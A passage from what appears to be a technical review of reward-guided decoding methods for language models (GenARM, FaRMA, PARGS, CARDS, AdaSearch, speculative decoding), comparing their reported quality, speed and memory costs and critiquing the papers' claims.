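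The result for Transfer Q conflicts with the original paper, in which Chakraborty and colleagues found that it won or tied against DPO on 70% to 77% of prompts, compared with 36% here. In their tests, Transfer Q steered the same DPO-tuned model it was compared against. Their comparison with Controlled Decoding, in which Transfer Q won or tied on 65% to 67% of prompts, is also weak because they had no code for that method and used an approximation without a trained scorer.

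ARGS is the most informative comparison for GenARM because it also learns from preferences and its reward model is about the same size. Training time does not explain GenARM's lead, since in a direct test its scorer took 12,162 seconds to train and an ordinary reward model took 11,722.

Kim, Kang and Kim (2026) also tested GenARM against ARGS in *SyRuP*. They trained both kinds of scorer on the same 65,000 comparisons, then measured how well three newer models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, followed their system prompts with each scorer. On a scale from 1 to 5, GenARM averaged 3.74, 4.08 and 4.18, and ARGS averaged 3.19, 3.86 and 4.00. With the smallest model, ARGS did slightly worse than no steering, which scored 3.25.

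### Why ARGS is nearly as fast

ARGS scores ten candidates per step and GenARM's scorer runs only once, but their running times differ by only 6%. Like RAD, ARGS caches the prefix, so the reward model processes only ten new tokens at each step. With a 2.7-billion-parameter base model, Khanov and colleagues found that ARGS took 1.9 times as long as greedy decoding.

Xu and colleagues' timings also imply that ARGS processed the ten candidates as a batch. At 16-bit precision, a 7B model has about 13.5 gigabytes of weights, which an A6000 needs at least 17 milliseconds to read from memory. One run of the base model and ten separate runs of the reward model would therefore take at least 190 milliseconds per token, but ARGS took 60 milliseconds and GenARM took 57. With batching, ARGS reads only two sets of weights per token, the same as GenARM.

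GenARM and ARGS won't be this close on all hardware. With a base model of 1.5 billion parameters, Kim and colleagues found that GenARM took 2.8 times as long per token as unsteered generation, while ARGS took 5.1 times as long. Peak memory was 6.4 gigabytes for GenARM and 10.2 for ARGS. Reading the weights of such a small model takes little time, so other work, such as handling ten copies of the cache, probably matters more.

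### A 7B scorer for a 70B model

GenARM is most useful to a developer who can train a 7B model but not a 70B one. Xu and colleagues tested this case with Tulu 2, a family of open models in 7B, 13B and 70B sizes. Each size has a version trained to follow instructions and a version further tuned on preferences with DPO. They trained one 7B scorer and used it to steer the non-DPO model of each size. An automated judge then compared the answers to 805 prompts with those of the non-DPO 7B model.

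GenARM did better than the DPO-tuned model at 7B and nearly matched it at 13B. At 70B, it recovered more than 70% of the gap in win rate between the untuned and tuned models, while the scorer added only about 10% to the computation.

The share of the gap that GenARM recovered depends on the opponent. Against GPT-4's answers, it recovered about half of the gap at 70B, or just over 60% after a correction for the judge's preference for long answers. GenARM also scored higher than Best-of-16 at every size when both were compared with the untuned 7B model. Against GPT-4 with the length correction, Best-of-N scored higher than both GenARM and the tuned 70B model. Xu and colleagues attribute this to Best-of-N's short answers, which the correction favors. GenARM beat Best-of-N when the two were compared directly.

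In these tests, ARGS produced gibberish at β = 1.5, the setting from its original experiments, so Xu and colleagues had to lower β to 0.4. Even then, its text often deteriorated as answers got longer. This fits the explanation that full-response reward models rate unfinished text unreliably, since longer answers require many more of these ratings.

### One label for hundreds of tokens

Shen, Mao and colleagues (2026) object in *LLMdoctor* that GenARM spreads a single preference label over a whole answer. The scorer can lower the loss by giving high rewards to neutral words such as "and" or "the", which dilutes the signal from the few words that matter. The objection is correct about the loss, which constrains only each answer's total reward. Over many comparisons, though, neutral words appear in both preferred and rejected answers, so rewarding them everywhere does little to lower the loss.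 The "respect" and "cruel" example shows that the scorer can learn sensible token rewards, but it is only one example.

LLMdoctor derives a separate reward for each token from the base model, which the paper calls the patient. The base model reads every training answer twice, once with an instruction to be helpful and once with an instruction to be unhelpful. A token's importance depends on how much its log-probability differs between the two readings:

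$$\Delta_t = \bigl|\log p_{\text{helpful}}(y_t) - \log p_{\text{unhelpful}}(y_t)\bigr|$$

The method rescales these differences, sets the small ones to zero, and makes the reward positive in preferred answers and negative in rejected ones. A smaller "doctor" model trains on these rewards and then steers the patient model. Its training objective requires the probabilities of all stretches of an answer to be consistent with one another, which is meant to keep the output varied.

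This gives zero reward to words that are about equally likely under both instructions. But because the formula uses the absolute difference, it wrongly gives a positive reward to a word in a preferred answer even when that word is much more typical of the unhelpful version. Shen and colleagues still report better results than earlier steering methods and even than DPO.

They also argue that GenARM limits a large model to the abilities of its small scorer, because the steered output comes to imitate the scorer. Under GenARM's sampling rule, the scorer fully determines the output only as β grows without limit. At β = 1, which Xu and colleagues used in the HH-RLHF test, the two models' log-probabilities have equal weight.

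### One adjustable scorer for several preferences

Users may want different balances between qualities such as helpfulness and harmlessness. GenARM handles this by training one scorer per quality and adding up their weighted scores:

$$z(v) = z_{\text{base}}(v) + \beta \sum_{i=1}^{k} \alpha_i \log \pi_i(v)$$

In this formula, k is the number of qualities, and the preference vector (α₁, ..., α_k) contains the user's weights. Xu and colleagues showed that this works with two scorers, but the system has to run all k scorers for every token.

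Separately trained scorers may also have different scales. Xu and colleagues used c = 0.5 for the helpfulness scorer and 0.01 for the harmlessness scorer. When they varied the two weights, they raised the harmlessness weight by five units for each unit they took from the helpfulness weight. Setting both weights to 0.5 may therefore not give the two qualities equal influence.

Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *PARM*, replaced the k scorers with one that takes the preference vector as an input. Their method builds on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves a model's large weight matrices unchanged and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product it adds to each of them. PARM puts a small square matrix W between the two:

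$$\theta(\alpha) = \theta_0 + s\, B\, W(\alpha)\, A$$

Here θ₀ is an original weight matrix and s is a fixed scale. One block of W is the same for all users, and a linear layer computes the other from the preference vector, so changing the balance changes only a few numbers in W. Lin and colleagues prove that if B and A have rank r, the possible products BWA span r² dimensions, compared with r for plain LoRA (64 instead of 8 when r = 8). The extra dimensions help when one scorer must cover many balances, but not when the balance is fixed, because plain LoRA could then learn the product BW as its first matrix.

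PARM needs one trained scorer, run once per token, however many qualities it has to balance. Lin and colleagues report that its output followed the requested balance more closely than GenARM's did, and that a 7B PARM could steer a 65B model.

*UniARM* by Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *UniARM*, keeps the single scorer but adjusts it differently.

 

It first computes features that all preferences share, and then scales and shifts them:

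$$\tilde h = (1 + \gamma) \odot h' + \eta$$

The vector h′ holds the shared features, ⊙ multiplies two vectors element by element, and γ and η depend on the user's preferences. The method obtains γ and η by converting a short description of each quality into a vector and averaging these vectors with the user's weights.

UniARM gives better results than PARM but is hardly any smaller. By the paper's formulas, the two have the same number of trainable parameters for two qualities, and the difference is tiny for more than two. On a test of helpfulness and harmlessness, Xie and colleagues report an 18.5% larger hypervolume, which measures how good the whole range of available trade-offs is. The match between requested weights and resulting rewards improved by 30.2%. Hypervolume depends on an arbitrary reference point, so the 18.5% figure is hard to interpret. When a small UniARM steered a larger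 model on the same task, the gains were only 9.1% in hypervolume and 6.8% in the match between weights and rewards.

For a fixed preference vector, an operator can merge UniARM's adjustments into the scorer's weights, so they add no delay. But users with different preferences would then need different merged weights, which makes their requests harder to process in one batch.

### Reading the base model's own states

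GenARM and its successors run a second language model on a prefix that the base model has already processed. Some newer scorers use the base model's internal vectors instead, which removes most of the extra computation.

SASA, the detoxification method by Ko and colleagues, does this with a linear classifier. It uses labelled text to find a boundary between toxic and non-toxic regions in the space of the base model's vectors. During generation, it tracks which side of the boundary the text is on and how far away, and shifts the token probabilities towards the non-toxic side. It reduced toxicity in Llama-3.1 8B Instruct as well as in the older models, where its results against RAD were mixed.

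SyRuP applies the idea to preferences about following a system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a chat model. A small attention module compares the conversation so far with the base model's vectors for the system prompt and produces a new vector. Each token's score is the dot product of this vector and the token's output vector in the base model, much as in RAD-Q. Kim and colleagues train only this module, using comparisons between finished answers.

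They add a second signal that needs no training. The base model also runs with a neutral system prompt, and the difference between the two sets of logits shows which tokens the real system prompt makes more likely. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5 1.5B, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

| Method | Score (1 to 5) | Time per token, relative to unsteered | Peak memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 3.25 | 1.00 | 2.9 |
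| ARGS | 3.19 | 5.13 | 10.2 |
| GenARM | 3.74 | 2.80 | 6.4 |
| SyRuP, trained module only | 3.43 | 1.04 | 3.1 |
| SyRuP, logit difference only | 3.68 | 2.02 | 3.0 |
| SyRuP, both | 3.95 | 2.18 | 3.1 |

The trained module adds only 4% to the time, but on its own it does worse than GenARM. The full system, SyRuP, does better than GenARM mainly because of the logit difference, which requires a second run of the base model. Its lead nearly disappears on IFEval, a test in which a program checks whether answers obey explicit instructions. Averaged over three base models, SyRuP scored 59.2% there and GenARM 58.5%.

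A scorer of this kind works only with the base model whose vectors it was trained on. Kim and colleagues had to train a new module for each of their three models, while a GenARM scorer can steer any model with the same tokenizer. An operator needs access to the base model's internal states as well as its logits.

*Rethinking Personalized Generation* (Ma, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) goes further, using a scorer with only 1 to 30 million parameters. The scorer takes the base model's vectors for the request, the user's history and the answer, and predicts how closely the answer resembles what that user would have written. It is trained on word overlap with the user's own text instead of preference labels. When the base model is uncertain about the next token, the program computes how to change the current vector to raise the predicted score, and favors tokens whose output vectors point in that direction.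 This requires only one generation, but it achieved only part of the improvement that came from using the same scorer to choose among many finished answers.

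## FaRMA: scoring a prefix by its best continuation

FaRMA, short for Faster Reward Model for Alignment, is a one-pass scorer that learns from comparisons between finished answers, as GenARM does. It differs in what a prefix's score means. Controlled Decoding and Value Augmented Sampling aim to score a prefix by the average reward of the answers the base model would go on to write. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* that a prefix should instead get the reward of the best answer it can still lead to. They are right that the average can be badly misleading, but the maximum can be too.

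### Two alternating losses

FaRMA has the same architecture as an ordinary language model and starts from its weights. Given the first i − 1 tokens of an answer, it outputs one number for each token in the vocabulary. Training turns each number into a score for the prefix extended by that token. In the formulas below, V(y₁:ᵢ) is the score of the first i tokens, and the prompt is omitted.

One loss uses human preferences. It is the usual loss for comparisons, with V as the reward, and it applies only to finished answers.

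The other loss uses no preference labels. It requires the score of an unfinished answer to equal the highest score among its possible next tokens:

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\Bigl[V(y_{1:i}) - \max_{v} V(y_{1:i}, v)\Bigr]^2$$

If the scorer in the café example rates "awful", "great" and "okay" at 0.1, 0.9 and 0.5, the prefix should score 0.9, the highest of the three, compared with its average value of 0.41. If the scorer gave the prefix 0.5, the loss would be ½ × (0.9 − 0.5)², or 0.08.

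Applying this constraint at every position carries rewards backwards from the end of the text. Rashid (2026) proves by induction that a scorer satisfying the constraint everywhere gives each prefix the reward of the best finished answer that starts with that prefix. The proof is in *Efficient Inference-time Control and Alignment*, a doctoral thesis with the latest version of the work. The constraint is a form of Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, with no reward until the end of the text.

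Training alternates between the two losses. For summarization, there were five rounds, each using 8,000 comparisons and then 8,000 unfinished answers. All the unfinished answers are beginnings of answers that people preferred.

### The cost of taking a maximum

Computing the maximum requires a score for every possible next token. Llama 3.2, one of the base models in the experiments, has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so a scorer that evaluates one candidate at a time would need about 128,000 evaluations for each position in each training text, while FaRMA needs one forward pass. Rashid and colleagues therefore say that this training would not be possible with the per-candidate scorers of earlier methods.

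That is true of a maximum over the whole vocabulary, but a per-candidate scorer could take the maximum over the base model's 20 most likely tokens. This smaller maximum might even be a better target, because decoding ignores the other tokens anyway and the highest of many noisy scores tends to be too high. If 128,000 tokens all had the same true value and the scorer made independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest score would be about 0.44 too high on average, compared with 0.19 for 20 tokens. Real errors are not independent, but Han and colleagues had trouble even with an average over the whole vocabulary, and suspected bad scores for rare tokens. A maximum is more exposed to this problem because one bad score is enough to change it.

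FaRMA's training does little to correct such scores. The constraint covers only prefixes of preferred answers, so if a token never follows a given prefix in the data, its score after that prefix has no target. That score can still set the target for the prefix itself.

### PARGS and the frequency of openings

Rashid and colleagues criticize two earlier approaches, the first of which, PARGS, is their own. Much of the same team introduced it in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (2024) to fix a flaw in ARGS, which uses a full-response reward model to rate unfinished text. They proved that training on finished answers leaves the scores of unfinished ones arbitrary. In the extreme case, a model could score every prefix zero and assign the whole reward at the last token without increasing its training loss.

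Rashid also tested this by having two people judge 40 pairs of summaries, ten at each of four lengths. The reward model's rankings matched theirs on 80% of the pairs of complete summaries, but on only 43% to 50% of the pairs cut off at a quarter, half or three quarters of their length. Ten pairs per length is very few, but the result fits the theory.

PARGS trains a per-candidate scorer directly on prefixes. Its loss treats the first i tokens of the preferred answer as better than the first i tokens of the rejected one, for every i. This assumption is often false, since a bad answer can begin well. To test it, Rashid cut rejected summaries at a quarter of their length and had the base model complete each one three times. The preferred summary scored higher than the completions 62% of the time, and 60% when the cut was at the halfway point. The assumption holds more often than not in this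 test, though the preferred summaries may have won partly because the base model writes poorly, not because the rejected openings were worse.

The counterexample to PARGS needs only three comparisons. Suppose the question is how to report a broken heater, and answers begin with "Call" or "Write".

| Preferred answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|
| "Call", with the best ending | "Write" |
| "Write" | "Call", with a weak ending |
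| "Write" | "Call", with another weak ending |

The best answer begins with "Call", but that opening wins only one comparison in three. A scorer that fits the data perfectly must satisfy

$$\sigma\bigl(V(\text{Call}) - V(\text{Write})\bigr) = \tfrac{1}{3}$$

so "Call" scores 0.69 lower than "Write". At β = 1, steering would double the odds of "Write" relative to "Call". If the first comparison appeared four times in the data instead of once, "Call" would win four out of six and come out ahead, although nobody's preferences had changed.

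PARGS may still be right to choose "Write", which is safer if whatever finishes the answer usually gives "Call" a weak ending. The problem is that the frequencies come from the dataset, which may have little to do with how the steered system would continue.

In the PARGS paper's tests on summaries by GPT-2 Large, GPT-4 preferred PARGS to ARGS in 73% of comparisons and to DPO in 59%. When Llama-2 7B generated dialogue, however, PARGS beat DPO only 27% of the time and tied 14%. PARGS is also slow. Rashid estimates that scoring ten candidates adds 4.3 times the computation of GPT-2 Large, but this includes only one new token per candidate. The true figure is higher because the scorer, DeBERTa, processes text in both directions and can't reuse its computation on the prefix.

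### Average, maximum or something in between

The counterexample to scoring by average value has two openings. After the risky one, the base model is equally likely to write an answer with a reward of 6 or one with a reward of −6. After the safe one, it always writes an answer with a reward of 4. The average values are 0 and 4, so a scorer like Controlled Decoding's favors the safe opening, even though the best answer starts with the risky one. FaRMA's target is the reward of the best continuation, which is 6 for the risky opening and 4 for the safe one.

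Whether 6 is the right score depends on how the system chooses the ending. It should take the risky opening if it can reliably choose the good ending, and avoid that opening if it will pick an ending at random. Guided decoding is usually between these extremes, because it favors the good ending but may still draw the bad one.

The KL objective for whole responses determines how much credit the risky opening should get. Its exact target, which Zhou and colleagues use in Q♯, is (1/β) log of the average of e^{βr} over the base model's continuations. For the risky opening, this is (1/β) log of ½(e^{6β} + e^{−6β}). The safe opening scores 4 under every target. The last column gives the average reward after the risky opening if the system also steered the choice of ending at the same β.

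| β | Average value | Exact value | Maximum | Average reward after steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 1.7 | 6 | 3.2 |
| 0.34 | 0 | 4.0 | 6 | 5.8 |
| 1 | 0 | 5.3 | 6 | 6.0 |
| 10 | 0 | 5.9 | 6 | 6.0 |

At β = 0.1 the maximum is clearly wrong, because the system would choose the good ending only 77% of the time and get an average reward of 3.2, less than the 4 it could have had for certain. The exact value rises above 4 near β = 0.34. It is lower than the steered reward because it subtracts a penalty for moving away from the base model, equal to the KL divergence divided by β.

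Suppose the base model is equally likely to write either opening. At β = 0.1, the exact rule picks the risky one 44% of the time, compared with 40% for average values and 55% for the maximum. At β = 1, the exact rule picks it 79% of the time, compared with 2% for average values and 88% for the maximum. So the criticism of average values is strong when steering is strong, at least in this example. Zhou and colleagues prove that average values can lead to a lower reward and a higher KL divergence at the same time.

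However, this example favors the maximum, because the best ending has a probability of one half. Suppose the base model generates that ending only one time in a million, and otherwise generates the ending with a reward of −6. The maximum is still 6, but the exact value at β = 1 is −5.8. A perfectly steered system would reach the good ending only 14% of the time, and with a top-k cutoff it would probably never reach it.

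Rashid and colleagues argue that a prefix's value should not depend on the base model, since the base model is what alignment is supposed to improve. But in guided decoding, the base model still proposes every candidate, and its logits are one of the two parts of the steering rule. If its continuations with the highest reward have a total probability of p, the exact value can fall below the maximum reward by as much as (1/β) log(1/p). At β = 1.5, the best setting in the summarization experiment, this maximum gap is 0.46 for p = 0.5 and 4.6 for p = 0.001. The rewards of FaRMA's summaries had a standard deviation of about 1.5, so an error of 4.6 would be about three standard deviations.

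Scoring a prefix by its true maximum would also be nearly useless for many tasks. Almost any bad opening can lead to a good answer if the next sentence is "Sorry, that was wrong" and a correct answer follows. Most openings would then have almost the same score, so the scores would hardly guide generation. FaRMA's theorem doesn't rule this out. It guarantees only that prefixes of the best answer score at least as high as any others, and it assumes unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible scorer.

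Estimating the exact target takes many samples at high β, because a few rare continuations with high rewards dominate the average of e^{βr}. Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Tree Reward-Aligned Search for TREASURE in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, start from the same formula for models that fill in masked words in any order. Because sampled completions were too noisy, they replace the formula with the reward of one provisional text, made by filling each gap with the most likely word.

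### Rewards, diversity and mathematics

Rashid tested FaRMA on summaries of Reddit posts with Llama 3.2 1B as the base model and on HH-RLHF dialogue with Pythia 2.8B. The scorers in the table are the same size as the base models. A separate full-response reward model rated 100 summaries and 50 dialogue answers per method. The times are for the whole set, and the ± figures are standard errors.

| Method | Summary reward | Minutes | Dialogue reward | Minutes |
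|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0.98 ± 0.18 | 2 | 1.18 ± 0.12 | 2 |
| Controlled Decoding | 1.15 ± 0.16 | 29 | 1.24 ± 0.13 | 27 |
| ARGS | 1.46 ± 0.16 | 32 | 1.41 ± 0.18 | 26 |
| PARGS | 1.56 ± 0.19 | 31 | 1.63 ± 0.17 | 31 |
| CARDS | 1.73 ± 0.16 | 17 | 1.92 ± 0.19 | 20 |
| FaRMA | 2.05 ± 0.15 | 5 | 1.80 ± 0.18 | 5 |
| DPO | 2.08 ± 0.18 | 2 | 1.73 ± 0.17 | 2 |
| PPO | 2.05 ± 0.14 | 2 | 1.92 ± 0.22 | 2 |

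FaRMA did clearly better than Controlled Decoding on both tasks and about as well as the two retraining methods. Its lead over PARGS was about two standard errors on summaries and less than one in dialogue. Its dialogue answers were the longest of the token-by-token methods, about 90 tokens compared with 63 to 77. This may have raised its score if the reward model gives longer answers higher scores. CARDS's result depends on its acceptance threshold, which Rashid set to DPO's average reward. With a higher threshold, CARDS reached 2.60 on summaries but took 78 minutes.

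On a third dataset, UltraFeedback, with a 7B base model, PARGS had the highest reward (−1.01), ahead of FaRMA (−1.20), DPO (−1.22) and the unsteered model (−1.62). With 50 samples and standard errors between 0.2 and 0.3, the top three are practically tied. FaRMA took 11 minutes, compared with 50 for PARGS.

GPT-4 also compared each method's answers with FaRMA's. Rashid describes FaRMA's win rate as competitive with those of the slower steering methods on both tasks, and describes DPO's and PPO's results as favorable.

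Rashid measured diversity by generating ten answers per prompt and computing their ROUGE-L overlap, where a lower score means more varied text. In dialogue, FaRMA scored 0.24, the unsteered model 0.29, PARGS and Controlled Decoding 0.33, and DPO 0.34. On summaries, FaRMA scored 0.21, about the same as the unsteered model and the retraining methods. Steering normally concentrates probability on fewer tokens, so it is odd that FaRMA's dialogue answers were more varied than the unsteered model's. ROUGE-L doesn't distinguish useful variety from answers that go off topic. One of FaRMA's published samples recommends a book by John Rawls, *The Ethics of Autonomy*, which Rawls never wrote.

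The thesis adds a test on mathematics with Qwen2.5 1.5B.

| Method | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 43.4% | 29.4% |
| DPO | 55.1% | 36.8% |
| FaRMA | 68.9% | 43.4% |

These gains are large, but the unsteered model sampled its answers, and one badly sampled token can ruin a calculation. Always taking the most likely token might have recovered part of the gain without a scorer. It is also hard to attribute the gains to scoring each prefix by its best continuation. A wrong step can always be corrected later, so the true maximum would be nearly the same for every unfinished solution. The scorer probably learned something closer to how promising a solution looks.

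None of these experiments isolates the effect of the training target. FaRMA also differs from the Controlled Decoding baseline in its architecture and training data, so its higher rewards are weak evidence that the maximum is a better target than the average. A better test would be to train the same one-pass scorer on the same data with each of the three targets. A comparison with GenARM would also help, because GenARM is a one-pass scorer that learns from the same kind of data without any constraint on prefixes.

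### Where the speed-up comes from

FaRMA took 2.99 seconds per summary, while the per-candidate methods took about 19.4 seconds, or 6.5 times as long. Those methods scored k = 10 candidates for each token, which required one run of the base model and ten runs of a scorer the same size. An average summary took 657 model calls with ARGS and 107 with FaRMA. A larger k would widen the gap because it would slow down only the per-candidate methods.

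Each call took about 30 milliseconds for ARGS and 28 for FaRMA, which suggests that ARGS gained almost nothing from batching its ten candidates. ARGS was much closer in speed to GenARM, another one-pass scorer, in the tests by Xu and colleagues and by Kim and colleagues. The figure of 6.5 therefore reflects the baselines' slow implementation as well as FaRMA's design. The Controlled Decoding baseline also made ten scorer calls per token, although Mudgal and colleagues describe a version that needs only one.

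FaRMA was 3.4 times as fast as CARDS on summaries, but it took about 2.5 times as long as unsteered generation. A smaller scorer reduces that overhead. In dialogue, generation took 2 minutes, to the nearest minute, both with a 400-million-parameter scorer and without steering. The reward was 1.49 with the smaller scorer, 1.80 with the full-size scorer and 1.18 without steering.

The alternative is to retrain the base model, which adds nothing to generation time. On one A100 GPU, training FaRMA for summaries took 82 minutes and used 8 gigabytes of memory, while DPO took 254 minutes and used 28 gigabytes. FaRMA saves nearly three hours of training but adds about 1.8 seconds to every summary, so at these speeds DPO would need less total time after roughly 6,000 summaries.

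## Using the accurate model less often: segments, drafts and cached guidance

FaRMA and GenARM save time by replacing the full-response reward model with a faster scorer. A developer can also keep the accurate reward model and run it less often, for example once per phrase or reasoning step instead of once per candidate token. Some methods also let a small model write most of the text, so the large base model runs less often too.

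### CARDS: accepting or rejecting whole segments

Scores from a full-response reward model are especially doubtful when a text stops in the middle of a phrase. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment*, therefore score an answer only at natural breaks. Their method, CARDS, finds the breaks from the entropy of the base model's next-token probabilities:

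$$H(x) = -\sum_v p(v \mid x) \log p(v \mid x)$$

Entropy is low in the middle of a phrase such as "as soon as possible", where the next word is almost certain, and high where a new thought could begin in many ways. When entropy reaches a threshold, the program ends the segment just before the uncertain token. For LLaMA 7B the threshold was 3.0, the entropy of a choice among about 20 equally likely tokens. A segment also ends at a length limit, such as 32 tokens.

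The reward model then scores the answer so far, including the new segment, and the program keeps the segment with probability

$$\min\bigl(1,\; e^{\beta (r - \tau)}\bigr)$$

If a segment is rejected, the base model writes another from the same starting point. The required reward τ starts halfway between the reward model's score for the prompt alone and a final goal (8.5 for LLaMA 7B), and rises steadily to the goal as the answer gets longer. Li and colleagues used a steering strength equivalent to β = 1.4, so a segment that scores one point below τ still has a 24% chance of being accepted.

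They want each segment s to follow the base model's distribution multiplied by e to the power of βr. Rejection sampling achieves this exactly only if τ is at least as high as the best possible reward, and then it would reject nearly everything. With a lower τ, the distribution of accepted segments is

$$q(s) \propto p(s)\, \min\bigl(e^{\beta r},\, e^{\beta \tau}\bigr)$$

CARDS therefore makes poor segments rarer but treats all segments above τ alike. Under the intended distribution, a segment three points above τ would get 17 times the weight of a segment one point above τ.

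The table gives the cost of answers of up to 128 tokens on a single GPU, an NVIDIA A6000 or L40S.

| Method, LLaMA 7B | Base model runs | Reward model runs | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-20 | 2,560 | 20 | 141 |
| ARGS, 40 candidates per token | 128 | 5,120 | 143 |
| CARDS | 833 | 39 | 45 |

CARDS generated 833 tokens to keep at most 128. It proposed about 39 segments averaging 21 tokens each and rejected roughly 85% of them. GPT-4 scored CARDS's answers 6.3 out of 10 on average, compared with 5.8 for both Best-of-20 and ARGS and 5.3 for the unsteered model.

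### Why CARDS looks fast in one paper and slow in another

CARDS took a third as long as ARGS in the CARDS paper, but 11 times as long in the GenARM comparison by Xu and colleagues. Both papers used a LLaMA 7B model and 128-token answers. Most of the reversal comes from ARGS, whose time fell from 143 seconds to less than 8, while the time for CARDS rose only from 45 seconds to 87.

Li and colleagues gave ARGS 40 candidates per token and counted each one as a separate run of the reward model. The 143 seconds come to 27 milliseconds per run, so their implementation apparently gained little speed from processing candidates together. Xu and colleagues used only ten candidates, which their reward model apparently processed as a batch.

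Best-of-20 has the same problem in the CARDS paper. It took 141 seconds, which equals 2,560 runs of about 55 milliseconds each, roughly the time needed to generate 20 answers one after another. A GPU with enough memory could generate them together in a fraction of that time. CARDS can't batch its attempts as easily, because it starts each one only after rejecting the last. The reported saving of about 70% is therefore relative to slow versions of the alternatives.

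GenARM was likely to be faster than CARDS because it needs 256 model runs for 128 tokens, while CARDS needed 873. But CARDS also took nearly twice as long in the GenARM comparison as in its own paper. One possible reason is a stricter reward goal. In the FaRMA experiments, a higher acceptance threshold made CARDS several times slower.

Serving several users at once is also awkward, because their segments end at different points. Li and colleagues tried ending all the segments in a batch together, based on the batch's average entropy. With Mistral 7B, the average reward fell from 12.2 for one prompt at a time to 10.8 for two and 9.7 for four.

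### AdaSearch: more attempts at the opening

AdaSearch, the method in *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (Quamar, Areeb and colleagues, 2025), generates text in fixed-length blocks and keeps the best of several candidates for each, much like the blockwise selection in Controlled Decoding. The number of candidates varies from block to block. For a 128-token answer in four 32-token blocks, the base model writes 64 candidates for the first block, then 32, 16 and 8. That makes 120 blocks, or 3,840 tokens, the same as for Best-of-30.

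The opening is favored because candidates differ most there, and extra candidates help little when they all have about the same score. On 50 prompts, the variance in reward among candidates fell by nearly 46% from the first block to the second, and by more than 75% by the fourth.

Quamar and colleagues tested eight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 300 prompts from HH-RLHF. GPT-4.1 compared each method's answer with the unsteered model's and chose the less harmful one. Averaged over the eight models, Best-of-30 beat the unsteered model in 70.5% of comparisons. Blockwise selection with 30 candidates for every block won 75.4%, while schedules that favored early blocks won 76.9% and those that favored late blocks won 72.5%. The distribution of candidates across blocks therefore matters, but choosing block by block accounts for about three quarters of the early-block schedules' gain over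 Best-of-30. The pattern was similar on GSM8K, where the results again show which answers GPT-4.1 preferred, not the share of correct answers.

Equal numbers of tokens do not mean equal time or computation, either. AdaSearch runs the reward model 120 times per answer instead of 30, although the extra runs add little time or computation with the 300-million-parameter reward model in the HH-RLHF test.

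### Can the score of an opening predict the final score?

CARDS and AdaSearch both use a reward model to score an answer before it is complete. Li and colleagues report that scores at uncertainty-based breaks correlate strongly with final scores, more so than scores at fixed intervals. Quamar and colleagues argue that fixed blocks are good enough. On 50 HH-RLHF prompts, they found a correlation of 0.51 between the score after the first block and the final score, and 0.97 after the third.

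The second number is less impressive than it looks, because the third block ends at token 96 and the answers had at most 128 tokens. The reward model had therefore already scored at least three quarters of the text, and any answer that ended by then would have had the same score both times. The first number, a correlation of 0.51, matters more because AdaSearch makes more than half of its attempts in the first block. At that correlation, the early score accounts for only 26% of the variation in the final score. If the test used one answer per prompt, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about 0.27 to 0.69.

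A correlation across prompts can also be misleading, because some questions lead to low scores whatever the model writes. This raises the correlation but doesn't help the program choose between two openings for the same question. A better test would take many openings for each prompt, complete each opening several times, and compare their average final scores.

*TreeBoN* (Qiu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) tested answers longer than 128 tokens and found little correlation between the score at a third of the length and the final score, even when the segments were semantically complete. The favorable results may therefore hold only for short answers. TreeBoN is a competing method, but its result is consistent with the trouble ARGS had with long answers.

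### Ordinary speculative decoding

Speculative decoding makes a large model faster without changing what it writes. A small draft model proposes several tokens, and the large target model processes them all in one run, which takes little longer than processing one. The program then checks the tokens in order and accepts each with probability

$$\min\Bigl(1,\; \frac{p_{\text{target}}(v \mid x)}{p_{\text{draft}}(v \mid x)}\Bigr)$$

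At the first rejection, it discards the remaining draft tokens and samples a replacement from the tokens that the target model gives a higher probability than the draft model does, in proportion to the difference.

In the café example, the base model's probabilities are 0.55 for "awful", 0.33 for "great" and 0.12 for "okay". Suppose the draft model's are 0.40, 0.50 and 0.10. The program always accepts "awful" and "okay" but accepts "great" only 66% of the time, so it rejects 17% of all proposals. It replaces 15% of all proposals with "awful" and 2% with "okay", which gives exactly the base model's probabilities.

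The rule does not depend on quality, so the program will probably reject a correct step if the draft model writes it in words that the target model would rarely use. The reward-guided variants change the rule in different ways.

### A reward model as the judge of drafts

Liao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-Guided Speculative Decoding for Efficient LLM Reasoning*, removed the comparison of probabilities. In their method, RSD, the draft model writes one reasoning step, up to a blank line. A process reward model, which learns from judgments of individual steps, scores it from 0 to 1. The program keeps the step if the score is at least 0.7. Otherwise the target model writes the step instead, and the program keeps this version without checking its score. The resulting distribution is a mixture:

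$$q(s) = a(s)\, p_{\text{draft}}(s) + \nu\, p_{\text{target}}(s)$$

Here a(s) is 1 for steps that score at least 0.7 and 0 for others, and ν is the probability that the draft model's step scores below 0.7. The resulting distribution differs from both the target model's distribution and a reward-tilted version of it. Liao and colleagues prove that a sharp threshold gives the highest expected reward for a given limit on how often the target model writes. They also prove that if the target model's expected reward is at least as high as the draft model's, the resulting distribution's is too.

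With a 7B draft model, a 72B target and a 7B reward model from 2024, RSD solved 88.0% of the problems in MATH-500, compared with 85.6% for the target alone, and used up to 4.4 times fewer arithmetic operations. The experiments ran on A100 GPUs, but the 4.4 is an estimate from model sizes and token counts, not a measured time. The draft model alone already solves 83.2% of the problems. On science questions from the MMLU benchmark, where the draft model is 14 points behind the target, RSD came within 1.4 points of the target.

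RSD did much worse when Liao and colleagues tested it on general requests instead of mathematics, with a full-response reward model instead of a process reward model. They used Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters and compared the answers with GPT-4 Turbo's. The small model won 7.1% of the comparisons, the large one 24.5% and RSD 18.9%. They had not tuned the threshold, which may explain part of the shortfall. The reward model also had 8 billion parameters, so running it on every draft step used much of the computation that RSD is meant to save.

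### Guided Speculative Inference: correcting for the draft model

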